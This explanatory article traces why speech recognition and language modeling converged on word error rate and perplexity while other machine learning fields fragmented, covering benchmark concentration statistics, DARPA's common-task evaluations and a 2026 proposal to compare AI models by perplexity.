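# Why some machine learning fields agreed on one metric and others did not

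## What does it mean for a research field to agree on a metric?

Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from data, and most of their papers compare a new system with older ones by giving each a score on some test. In some fields, nearly everyone came to report the same metric. Speech recognition has word error rate (roughly, the proportion of words a system gets wrong), and language modeling has perplexity (how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text). Image classification had top-5 error, which is how often the right label is missing from a system's five best guesses. Machine translation had BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

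Dialogue research, fairness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) never settled on a single metric. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching them, doesn't have one either. Whether alignment could get one depends a good deal on why four other fields converged and the first three did not. "The field agrees on a metric" can describe several quite different situations, so comparing these fields requires careful wording.

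### The vocabulary

A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric, fixed so that researchers can compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the example of MNIST, which consists of small images of handwritten digits, the task of naming each digit, and accuracy as the metric. Ground truth means the answers counted as correct. In MNIST, it is the digit on each image's label, even when the handwriting is unclear.

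In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) also include adoption by a community of researchers in their definition of a benchmark. Adoption is better kept out of the definition, since hundreds of benchmarks exist that almost nobody has adopted.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. A mathematics test has little construct validity as a measure of reasoning if a system can pass it by recalling published solutions. The term comes from psychology. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, trace it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who held that the issue arises whenever a test stands in for a quality that cannot be measured directly.

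Meta-evaluation means testing the metric itself, usually by measuring how well it agrees with careful human judgment. In the benchmark *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI judges grade reviews of software designs. To check the AI judges, two people regraded 852 items. A single AI verdict matched a human's 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two humans matched each other (89.6%).

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, gave an example in an interview that Branford and Kraft cite. He said that for the Llama 4 release, Meta's team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, so the scores did not describe any one model.

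Convergence means that most papers in a field report the same metric and researchers accept it as evidence of progress. Fragmentation means that papers on the same problem report different metrics that nobody can convert into one another.

### Quantity, data, software, authority

A field can agree on the quantity to compute, the test data to compute it from, the software that runs the test and produces the score, and the use of that score to settle disputes. Fields often agree on some of these but not others, though people tend to assume that agreement on one means agreement on all.

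Research on satellite imagery uses standard quantities but has not settled on shared benchmarks. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on models that learn general features from images of the Earth, for later use in tasks such as crop or flood mapping. The papers report standard quantities, such as accuracy and mean intersection over union (the overlap between the area a model marks and the true area), but across 401 different benchmarks. Of the 143 papers they could check for overlap, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks.

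Using the same data as well as the same metric does not guarantee comparable scores. Two of the papers tested the same model, CROMA, on the same benchmark of cashew plantations; one reported an overlap of 30.1 and the other 62.2. Neither paper gives enough detail to explain the difference. They may have used different decoders, the component that turns a model's internal features into a map, or differed in some detail of the evaluation. For example, researchers can weight all classes equally or by size when averaging, and use the same name for both results. The CROMA gap is an extreme case. Corley and colleagues found 252 combinations of model, benchmark, metric and test procedure that at least two papers had reported, and the median gap between scores was only 0.1 points. Still, 47 of the gaps were at least 5 points, larger than many of the improvements that papers announce.

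On their account, the satellite field lacks an evaluation harness, a single versioned program that every group runs to produce its number. Language model researchers have several, but these have not made their scores consistent either. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. More than one organization had reported a score in only 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the audit's threshold of 5%. The threshold does not account for sampling noise, so some of these differences may mean little. More importantly, for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a score, so there was no second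 score to check it against.

Authority is the hardest of the four to see because it lies in what researchers do with a number once they have it. In its strong form, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the "iron rule", a phrase borrowed from Moritz Hardt, researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. Bernard Koch, a sociologist who studies the field, explained the appeal in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022): for a given task, there may be five graduate students who can read a paper and its code closely enough to judge the contribution, whereas anybody can read a score. Koch also noted that this puts pressure on authors, who may use a famous dataset even when they know of one that suits the problem better, because their paper needs the legitimacy.

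A score can lose that authority while everything else about it stays in place. Anyone can still download MNIST and compute accuracy on it, but the best methods reach about 99.87% and researchers regard it as solved. The same thing has happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that once featured in almost every language model release. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models come with no MMLU score at all. Several models had passed 90 on it, so it no longer separated the best from the rest. (Developers may also drop a test because of its cost, or because the result would not flatter them, and an outsider cannot always tell which.)

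### How to count agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of papers that report a given metric or benchmark. *SLR-Eval* provides a recent count for coding, covering 39 model releases by six large developers between October 2025 and October 2026, each of which reported at least one public coding benchmark. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line, appears in 34 of them (87%), and all six developers used it. The next most common, SWE-bench Pro, appears in 20. The count merges different versions of a benchmark, so at most 87% of the releases ran the same version of Terminal-Bench.

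A share describes one benchmark at a time. To describe the whole distribution, researchers borrow the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. Let x₁ to xₙ be the number of times a field uses each of n datasets, with mean x̄. Take the absolute difference between every pair, add them up, and scale:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Suppose a field has four datasets and uses them 97, 1, 1 and 1 times. The mean is 25. The popular dataset differs from each of the other three by 96, and those three don't differ from each other. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 2 × 3 × 96 = 576. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so G = 0.72. If the field used each dataset 25 times, every difference would be zero, so G would be zero.

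With four datasets the formula cannot exceed 0.75, even if one of them accounts for every use. A common correction therefore multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which raises the example from 0.72 to 0.96. It is not always clear whether a published figure includes this correction, and for small n the difference is large.

A worse problem with using the Gini to measure agreement is that it measures how unequally datasets are used, which is only a rough sign of a common standard. If a hundred papers all report the same four datasets, the field agrees almost completely and G is 0, but G is also 0 if each paper invents its own dataset. The benchmark counts in *SLR-Eval* give a Gini of about 0.56, and Corley and colleagues report 0.51 for satellite models. These values are close, yet in one field 87% of releases report the same benchmark, while in the other a third of the papers use none of the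 top ten. A Gini should therefore be reported with the share of papers that use the most common benchmarks.

### Dataset use from 2015 to 2020, and since

Koch, Denton and colleagues made the broadest count of this kind in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalog that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. They grouped the papers into 133 task communities, such as facial recognition and sentiment analysis, which together used 2,063 datasets 49,008 times. For each community, they computed the corrected Gini for every year with at least ten papers. They then used a regression to separate the trend over time from the effects of a community's size and age.

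Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, and by 2020 the median community had a Gini of 0.60. Natural language processing was a partial exception, with a weaker trend whose direction depended on how the regression was set up.

The communities still made datasets, and in the median community 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were its own. But papers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time, and 71.9% of the time in the median computer vision community. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation evaluated their systems on data built for that task. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

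The trend is more trustworthy than the level, which depends on how a community is defined. With all years pooled, the median Gini was 0.72. It fell to 0.65 when the study included smaller communities and to 0.48 when it added every subtask, though the authors warn against reading much into the last figure. Papers With Code held only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, but those papers received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing papers are mostly ones that few people cite. Because the study counted datasets, and two papers can compute different metrics on the same dataset, its results bear on agreement about test data but not on the other three kinds of agreement.

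Koch stressed to AIhub that the study also did not test whether concentration does harm. Koch and David Peterson later argued that it does. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they hold that methods such as boosting and support vector machines faded after about 2014 partly because the prevailing benchmarks favored deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale.

Nobody can continue the series from the same source, since Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to the education company Coursera. Later counts cover narrower areas and give mixed results. In the satellite papers, the Gini has been flat since 2023, but benchmarks that only a single paper uses have become much more common. There were 13 of them in 2022 and 98 in 2025. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) surveys 73 papers on a technique for training with data in which one class is rare, and finds that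 552 of their 775 datasets appear in only one paper. It also shows that such counts depend heavily on what counts as a separate dataset, because researchers derived many of these datasets from a few common sources. For example, "ecoli" appears in 29 of the papers, but 42 use either ecoli or one of its variants.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) reports a much higher Gini, 0.89, for language model benchmarks. Its index combines a benchmark's citations with its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and divides the credit among the institutions that wrote the benchmark. The index therefore measures prestige, which is closer to authority than to use, so 0.89 should not go on the same graph as 0.60.

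### Agreement is no evidence of validity

High values on these measures do not show that a field has picked a good metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain which assumptions are needed to draw conclusions from a score. If the test examples are independent of the systems being tested, are drawn at random from one population, and are numerous enough, then a system's average error on them estimates its error on new examples from that population. Broader claims need more assumptions. To conclude from one image benchmark that computers are getting better at classifying images, a researcher must also argue that the result holds for other sets of images and that the benchmark's task fairly represents image classification in general.

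A field's agreement on a metric doesn't make any of these assumptions true, and it makes the first somewhat less likely to hold. When thousands of researchers keep the ideas that scored well on one test set, their systems are no longer independent of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this can widen the estimate's margin of error considerably, though it doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate.

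The datasets of the UC Irvine repository, which opened in 1987, were a clear case of agreement without much validity in machine learning. Researchers spent years competing to classify the irises and mushrooms in them. Kiri Wagstaff, whose criticism Raji and colleagues retell, could find no effect of this work on botany or mycology, and doubted whether scientists in those fields needed an iris classifier.

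Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Branford and Kraft cite a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half offered no argument or evidence for their validity. Some have still become standards. Many evaluations of toxic language rely on RealToxicityPrompts, which is scored by a single automatic classifier, Perspective API, with documented biases. When every paper uses the same classifier, they all share its mistakes, and comparing papers will not reveal them. In a fragmented field, rival metrics would sometimes produce conflicting results, which would give researchers a reason to investigate.

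## How did speech recognition come to be judged by word error rate?

Speech recognition researchers adopted a common score after losing their funders' trust. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and wrote that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" (quoted in Liberman's 2010 obituary *Fred Jelinek*).

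In the letter, Pierce argued that people follow speech by guessing from what they already know, so a machine that could type out anything said to it would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also complained that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything reliable from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. A common score did much to answer this complaint about method, but it could not address his argument about intelligence and knowledge.

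Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition work for several years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. According to Liberman, most other groups in the United States either left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognizing single words, from a short list, spoken by one known person. IBM was the main exception.

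The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), made one large attempt to do better. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, dates the program to 1971–76 and records that Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the final specifications. The specifications limited semantic errors, meaning requests the system misunderstood, so a system could get a word wrong and still pass. But the contractors had built systems for different tasks, with different restrictions on what a speaker could say. Harpy's grammar allowed relatively few words at each point in a sentence, so nobody could fairly compare its error percentage with the others'. ARPA and the researchers also disagreed about whether a system that accepted only sentences from a fixed grammar was what the agency had paid for, and ARPA did not fund a successor.

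### Sears, Wayne and Pallett

For the next decade DARPA had no good way to tell whether its AI money was well spent. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites an official history in which program managers, who often lacked the expertise to judge the work, watched speakers for signs of nervousness. The grantees had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the managers.

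In 1985 Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's speech program on a small budget, proposed a competition. Each group would run its system on recordings it had not seen, the most accurate transcription would win, and all the groups would share their methods. At a workshop in February 1986, Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) in charge of evaluation and data collection (Baumann 1986, in the proceedings *Speech Recognition*).

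Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, usually gets the credit for what followed. Liberman writes that Wayne started the program in 1986, and Koch and Peterson write that he organized the first contest in 1987. However, Baumann (1987), in *Speech Recognition*, still names Sears as program manager at the workshop where groups reported the first results. Sears and Pallett probably set up the first tests, and Wayne turned them into DARPA's normal way of funding language research.

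Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had already been comparing algorithms since the 1970s by running them on fixed training and test data and computing a score automatically. (Perplexity came from the same research.) DARPA required separate organizations to do this together. Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method, in which research is organized around shared data, a withheld test set and an automatic score run by a neutral party.

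The shared data was the Resource Management corpus, a collection of recorded sentences like those a naval officer might put to a database of ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Roughly half the recordings were for training and half for testing, and the bureau chose which test recordings to release for each round. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first round, for which two contractors, CMU and the company BBN, each received 100 recorded sentences.

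The test was less secret and less neutral than the definition suggests. BBN had written the sentences, and both contractors had the full list from which the bureau drew the test, though not the test recordings. Pallett noted that some of the grammars they used, which defined the word sequences a recognizer should expect, had been adapted to that list, including the test sentences.

The first rounds also included live tests, in which three visitors read sentences aloud at each site. The systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour. The bureau dropped the live tests in June 1988 because they took a lot of work and, by then, seemed unnecessary. After that, the program, which had at first judged systems by demonstrations, relied on recordings and scoring software.

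### How the errors are counted

Word error rate compares a recognizer's output with a reference, which is a human transcript of what the speaker said. It counts substitutions (S), where the recognizer put a wrong word in place of the right one; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. If the reference has N words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The program first has to align the two texts, because if it compared them position by position, one missing word would make everything after it look wrong. It finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty by dynamic programming, working out the best alignment for short beginnings of the two texts and extending these step by step. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) gives the rules. A match has no penalty, a deletion has the same penalty as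 an insertion, and the two together have a larger penalty than a substitution. Because of the last rule, the program counts "fort" in place of "port" as one error rather than as a deletion plus an insertion.

Suppose someone says "show me the ships that left the port on Monday", which is ten words, and the recognizer makes one error of each kind:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
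| Reference | show | me | the | ships | that | left | the | – | port | on | Monday |
| Output | show | me | – | ships | that | left | the | big | fort | on | Monday |
| Error | | | D | | | | | I | S | | |

The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The program could also have matched "port" with "big" and counted "fort" as the insertion, but the total would be the same.

The recognizer got eight of the ten reference words right, so it also scores 80% on "percent correct", a measure that ignores insertions. BBN used "word accuracy" for 100 minus the error rate, here 70%. The two measures are easy to confuse and can differ greatly. Pallett's notes give typical error rates for the October 1987 systems running without a grammar: 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions. These add up to a word error rate of about 155%, although the systems got 20% of the words right. Word error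 rate has no upper limit because a recognizer can insert any number of words.

In March 1987 the bureau required only percent correct at the word level and made counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions optional. By June 1988 it required all three counts and their total. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, thought percent correct was more reliable, because scoring with the alignment that has the lowest total penalty tends to hide errors. In his simulation of a very poor recognizer, the scoring program estimated a deletion rate of 0.16% when the true rate was 26.9%, and an insertion rate of 73.2% when the true rate was 100%. Its estimate of percent correct was 19.4%, close to the true 19.0%. For a good recognizer, the estimated insertion rate was also close, at 2.46% against a true rate of 2.54%. Word error rate therefore became more trustworthy as recognizers improved.

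The agreed formula did not define what counts as a word. In the first round, each site used its own scoring software. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list treated it as one, and CMU's wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". The bureau combined the best features of several sites' programs into one program, distributed it to everybody, and standardized the spelling rules, so that "it's" counts as one word and the year 1987 as three.

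Some of the scoring rules changed later. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *June 1988 Benchmark Tests* explains that, from June 1988, a recognizer running without a grammar was not penalized for confusing words that sound alike, such as "to" and "two". The confusion counted as an error if the recognizer used a grammar, because it then had some means of telling the words apart.

### Rules against statistics

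CMU and BBN had built very different systems. CMU's researchers studied pictures of speech sounds, decided which features distinguished one sound from another, and drew the boundaries between categories by hand. Their dictionary used more than 150 rules to predict how pronunciations vary. The system also attached probabilities to its guesses. BBN used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a sequence of unseen states and learn the probabilities of each state and sound from recordings. BBN's researchers needed only a transcript of each training sentence, not labels for the individual sounds.

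In Koch and Peterson's account, BBN's system narrowly beat CMU's in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and then won decisively in 1988 after five more teams had joined. They give no scores, and Pallett's records suggest the contest was less clear-cut. In March 1987 the two systems processed different recordings. BBN's had trained on the four people who spoke its test sentences, while CMU's was tested on ten speakers it had not trained on, which is much harder. CMU also reported about a month after BBN. In his foreword, Baumann calls the exercise a dress rehearsal. The bureau first gave the same 300 sentences to systems that had trained on the test speakers and systems that had not in June 1988. Pallett (1989), in a summary of NIST's work, lists only four participants in the early tests (BBN, CMU, SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory), fewer than Koch and Peterson describe.

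A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence that statistical methods beat rules. Better evidence came from CMU itself, where Kai-Fu Lee built a new recognizer, Sphinx, on hidden Markov models. Sphinx worked for speakers who were not in its training data, so BBN's advantage in the first test does not explain Sphinx's success. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reported a word accuracy of 96% with a simple grammar and 82% without one. Raj Reddy, whose team had entered the rule-based system, co-wrote the paper.

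The shared test could also settle smaller questions that had been matters of opinion, such as whether a recognizer's dictionary should list the different ways people pronounce a word. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN's final report to DARPA, found that their system worked best with one pronunciation per word, contrary to what a linguist would expect, because extra pronunciations made different words look more alike and the statistical models already captured most of the variation. At BBN's suggestion, CMU removed the alternative pronunciations from Sphinx, and its performance "improved dramatically".

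The results carried authority in large part because both camps already accepted that a recognizer should output the words the speaker said, so neither could easily dismiss a test of exactly that. Everyone had the same scoring program and, from 1988, tested on the same recordings. People knew that word accuracy was a crude measure, as Koch and Peterson note, but years of argument had produced nothing better. According to BBN's John Makhoul, theoretically minded linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering" before the tests.

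A low error rate on the corpus did not guarantee a low error rate in real use. The simple grammar in the standard test allowed any pair of words that appeared in BBN's sentence patterns, so it never ruled out a correct answer in that test. When BBN tried the grammar on independent sentences, it excluded some word pairs that people used, and the error rate was 22%. A statistical grammar reduced the error rate to 10%.

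### "Like being in first grade again"

Many researchers disliked the tests. Liberman recalls complaints that frequent evaluation made people feel they were back in kindergarten, and he told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared it to first grade.

The research groups took part at first because they needed the money. According to *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), no other kind of speech program could have won funding in America at the time. BBN's contract ran from April 1985 to July 1989 whatever the scores, so Koch and Peterson can't be literally right about every round when they write that the winner of the competition would get the grant. Sears told the groups to adopt whatever worked, whoever had invented it. Jelinek, a guest at the 1986 workshop, warned that researchers would find this hard.

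*1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) describes tests that drew volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom alongside the paid contractors, so money does not explain why people kept joining. NIST had expected Bell Labs, where Pierce's letter had shut down the research, to join as early as February 1989. Liberman explains that the common task gave newcomers a well-defined problem, the data to work on it, and a community that shared their goals. It also gave researchers quick feedback, and people who had resented two official tests a year began testing their own systems every hour.

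The scores gave DARPA evidence of steady progress when there was no successful product to point to. On broadcast news, for example, the best word error rate fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot study to 13.5% in 1998. The test material changed between the two, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Not all words matter equally

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. A recognizer that drops "not" from "do not close the valve" gets the same score as one that drops "the", though only the first error could cause harm.

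The people who ran the first tests knew this. In notes from 1988, Pallett reported that missing "the"s made up a large share of the best systems' errors and usually left the meaning intact, and that "max" for "maximum" was arguably not an error. The bureau's software could identify both cases. Pallett let sites report the missing "the"s separately, but they still counted as errors in the official score, and the June 1988 rules barred sites from accepting synonyms. Pallett also turned down a proposal to check when each word began and ended, because someone would have had to mark the times by hand and the extra precision was not worth the effort.

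The case for weighting every word equally is mostly practical. Any other weighting requires someone to decide how much each word matters, which depends on the use. A wrong name, for example, may ruin a search but barely affect a summary. Equal weights are also arbitrary, but they give contestants less to argue about, and no one can adjust them to suit a particular system.

A more radical criticism is that transcription is the wrong goal. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, published by Bell Labs in 1989, called most uses of transcription without regard for meaning "rather artificial" and argued that a machine should be judged by whether it answers the question or carries out the command. NIST eventually moved partly in this direction but kept word error rate. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, describe how its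 broadcast news tests began with that metric and later added tests of finding information and tracking topics in recordings. A search test does not penalize transcription errors that don't affect the search.

Word error rate is still the standard score in 2026. Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognizers, averages it over several test sets and also reports speed. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead. Before scoring, a program removes differences in punctuation, capitals and number formats, for much the same reason the bureau had to rule on "San Diego". These choices matter more now than in 1987 because when a recognizer gets only a few words in a hundred wrong, a disagreement over how to write "twenty-five" can be a noticeable part of its score.

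Researchers no longer share one main test set. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) lists several in current use, including GigaSpeech, with 10,000 hours of English from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, and FLEURS, which covers 102 languages. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) points out that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggle when they are put to a different use. A company choosing a recognizer for phone calls would therefore do well to compute the word error rate on its own calls.

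## Why did language modeling settle on perplexity, and can rival laboratories share it?

A speech recognizer combines information about how words sound with a language model, a program that reads the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit the words that actually came next. Jelinek's group at IBM introduced it in 1977 to compare speech recognition tasks, and researchers have since used it on almost every kind of language model, including the ones behind today's chatbots.

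In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, proposed that AI developers also use perplexity to agree on limits to how far their models may advance. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied twelve days later with its own figures and several objections. Both companies accept that perplexity is a good research metric, but they disagree about how well it would work once a company had a reason to make its own score look bad.

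### How to compute it

Modern language models work with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token after reading the ones before it, the model's cross-entropy on the text is

H = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

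PP = 2^H

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that gave zero probability to a token that then appeared would have an infinite perplexity, however good its other predictions were.

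Researchers often use natural logarithms and raise e, rather than 2, to the result, which gives the same perplexity. They also call H the log-perplexity or the loss. Pretraining loss is a model's loss on unseen text after only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

A compression program that used the model's predictions would also need roughly 8 bits to store the text in the example, so predicting text well amounts to compressing it well.

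One more formula explains much of the metric's appeal. Suppose the true probabilities of the next token are p and the model predicts q. Its expected loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, regardless of the model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. A model therefore gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities, and its expected loss on text it has never seen cannot fall below H(p). Nobody knows the value of H(p) for English. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of printed passages and estimated it at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

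### The same text in different tokens

Perplexity per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the text in the example is 16 characters long, and a second model uses a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which splits the text into two tokens instead of four. If the second model gives the whole text the same probability as the first (1/256), the total is still 8 bits.

| | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per character |
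|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.5 |

The models predict the text equally well, yet one has four times the perplexity of the other. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters removes the discrepancy, because both models are scored on the same 16 characters. Researchers who work with several scripts often count bytes instead.

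This conversion works only if both models had to predict the complete text. The Penn Treebank was for years the standard test for language models, but in its best-known version, researchers had replaced every word outside the 10,000 most common with one placeholder. A model tested on that version never had to predict which rare word appeared, so nobody can convert its score into bits per character of the original newspaper articles.

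### A measure of difficulty

Given a recording A, IBM's recognizers searched for the word sequence W that maximized P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the language model supplies the second. If the language model leaves few plausible words at each point, the recognizer needs less information from the sound to choose among them.

In the 1970s, speech researchers commonly described a task by the size of its vocabulary. In *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks* (1977), Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words a grammar allowed at each point was an adequate measure of difficulty. A task with a thousand-word vocabulary is easy if only three words are ever likely to come next. Even a grammar that permits a hundred next words makes for an easy task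 if one of them nearly always occurs. Perplexity takes both the grammar and the probabilities into account. IBM's researchers also pointed out its weaknesses.

The DARPA evaluations gave an early indication of how well perplexity predicted errors. The simple grammar in the Resource Management test had a perplexity of about 60. Without it, a recognizer had to consider about 1,000 words at every point, which raised the perplexity about seventeenfold, and CMU's Sphinx made four to five times as many errors.

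It is harder to predict which of two language models will serve the same recognizer better. In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models* (1998), Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld tested whether perplexity could do this, using more than thirty models. Perplexity tracked word error rate very well among n-gram models (which predict a word from the previous few) trained on the same kind of text as the test. It did much worse among more varied models, and the researchers concluded that neither perplexity nor the alternatives they had devised predicted errors accurately enough to replace running the recognizer. A language model can lower its perplexity by assigning higher probability to words that the recognizer already identifies correctly, which doesn't prevent any errors. To prevent errors, it has to help the recognizer distinguish words that sound alike, such as "port" and "fort".

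Klakow and Peters were more positive in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity* (2002), where they found their data consistent with a power law linking the two measures. Together, these results suggest that perplexity was a good guide for comparing similar models but a poor one for comparing different kinds of models, a problem that came up again in 2026.

### Answers for free

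Perplexity spread mainly because it was easy to compute. Word error rate requires someone to type out what each speaker said, but perplexity requires no labeling because the next word is already in the text. Researchers could also compare two language models without building a speech recognizer or waiting for a slow one to finish.

The metric is also the training objective. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower its cross-entropy on the training text, and then compute the same formula on text they have held back. Training BBN's early recognizers made the recordings more probable under the model, but the test counted wrong words, and an improvement in the first did not guarantee one in the second.

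Finally, loss has no ceiling of the kind that makes most benchmarks obsolete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers no longer report, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Loss has a floor, H(p), but it doesn't depend on a human answer key, and models don't appear to have reached it.

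For a long time language modelers shared their test data too. They used the Penn Treebank, about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text, and later the One Billion Word Benchmark and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Then developers began training models on much of the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, against a previous best of 35.8. It omitted the Wikipedia tests and the One Billion Word Benchmark because GPT-3's training data contained all or much of that text. The Penn Treebank was still usable because it was older than the modern internet.

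Developers therefore moved to private test text. They still agreed on the metric but no longer computed it on the same data, and outsiders could rarely see the results.

Inside the companies, loss became more important. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, showed that test loss falls along a smooth curve as a model grows. The programming podcast CoRecursive still uses their main figure to explain pretraining. In it, loss falls as a power law in computation, data and number of parameters. With C for the amount of computation, the relationship is roughly

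L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^(−0.05)). A laboratory could therefore train a few small models and use their losses to predict the loss of a model that needs a hundred times as much computation, before training it. Laboratories could not make such predictions for any benchmark of exam questions.

The curve gives a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. One complaint, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, is that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". People were impressed because it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI's researchers knew this and trusted loss anyway. One of them, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, said that lower test loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious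 ways". According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind that model insisted on loss and perplexity as its core metrics rather than tests of particular tasks. By then, Kaplan and McCandlish had left to help found Anthropic, and both took part in the argument of 2026.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly draw on what a model learns when it is trained to compress a very large body of data. As a first step toward such comparisons, Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses, while acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

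*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's log-perplexity results on a fixed set of internal code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms per token, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model at 0.76. These numbers are far lower than for newspaper text because code is repetitive.

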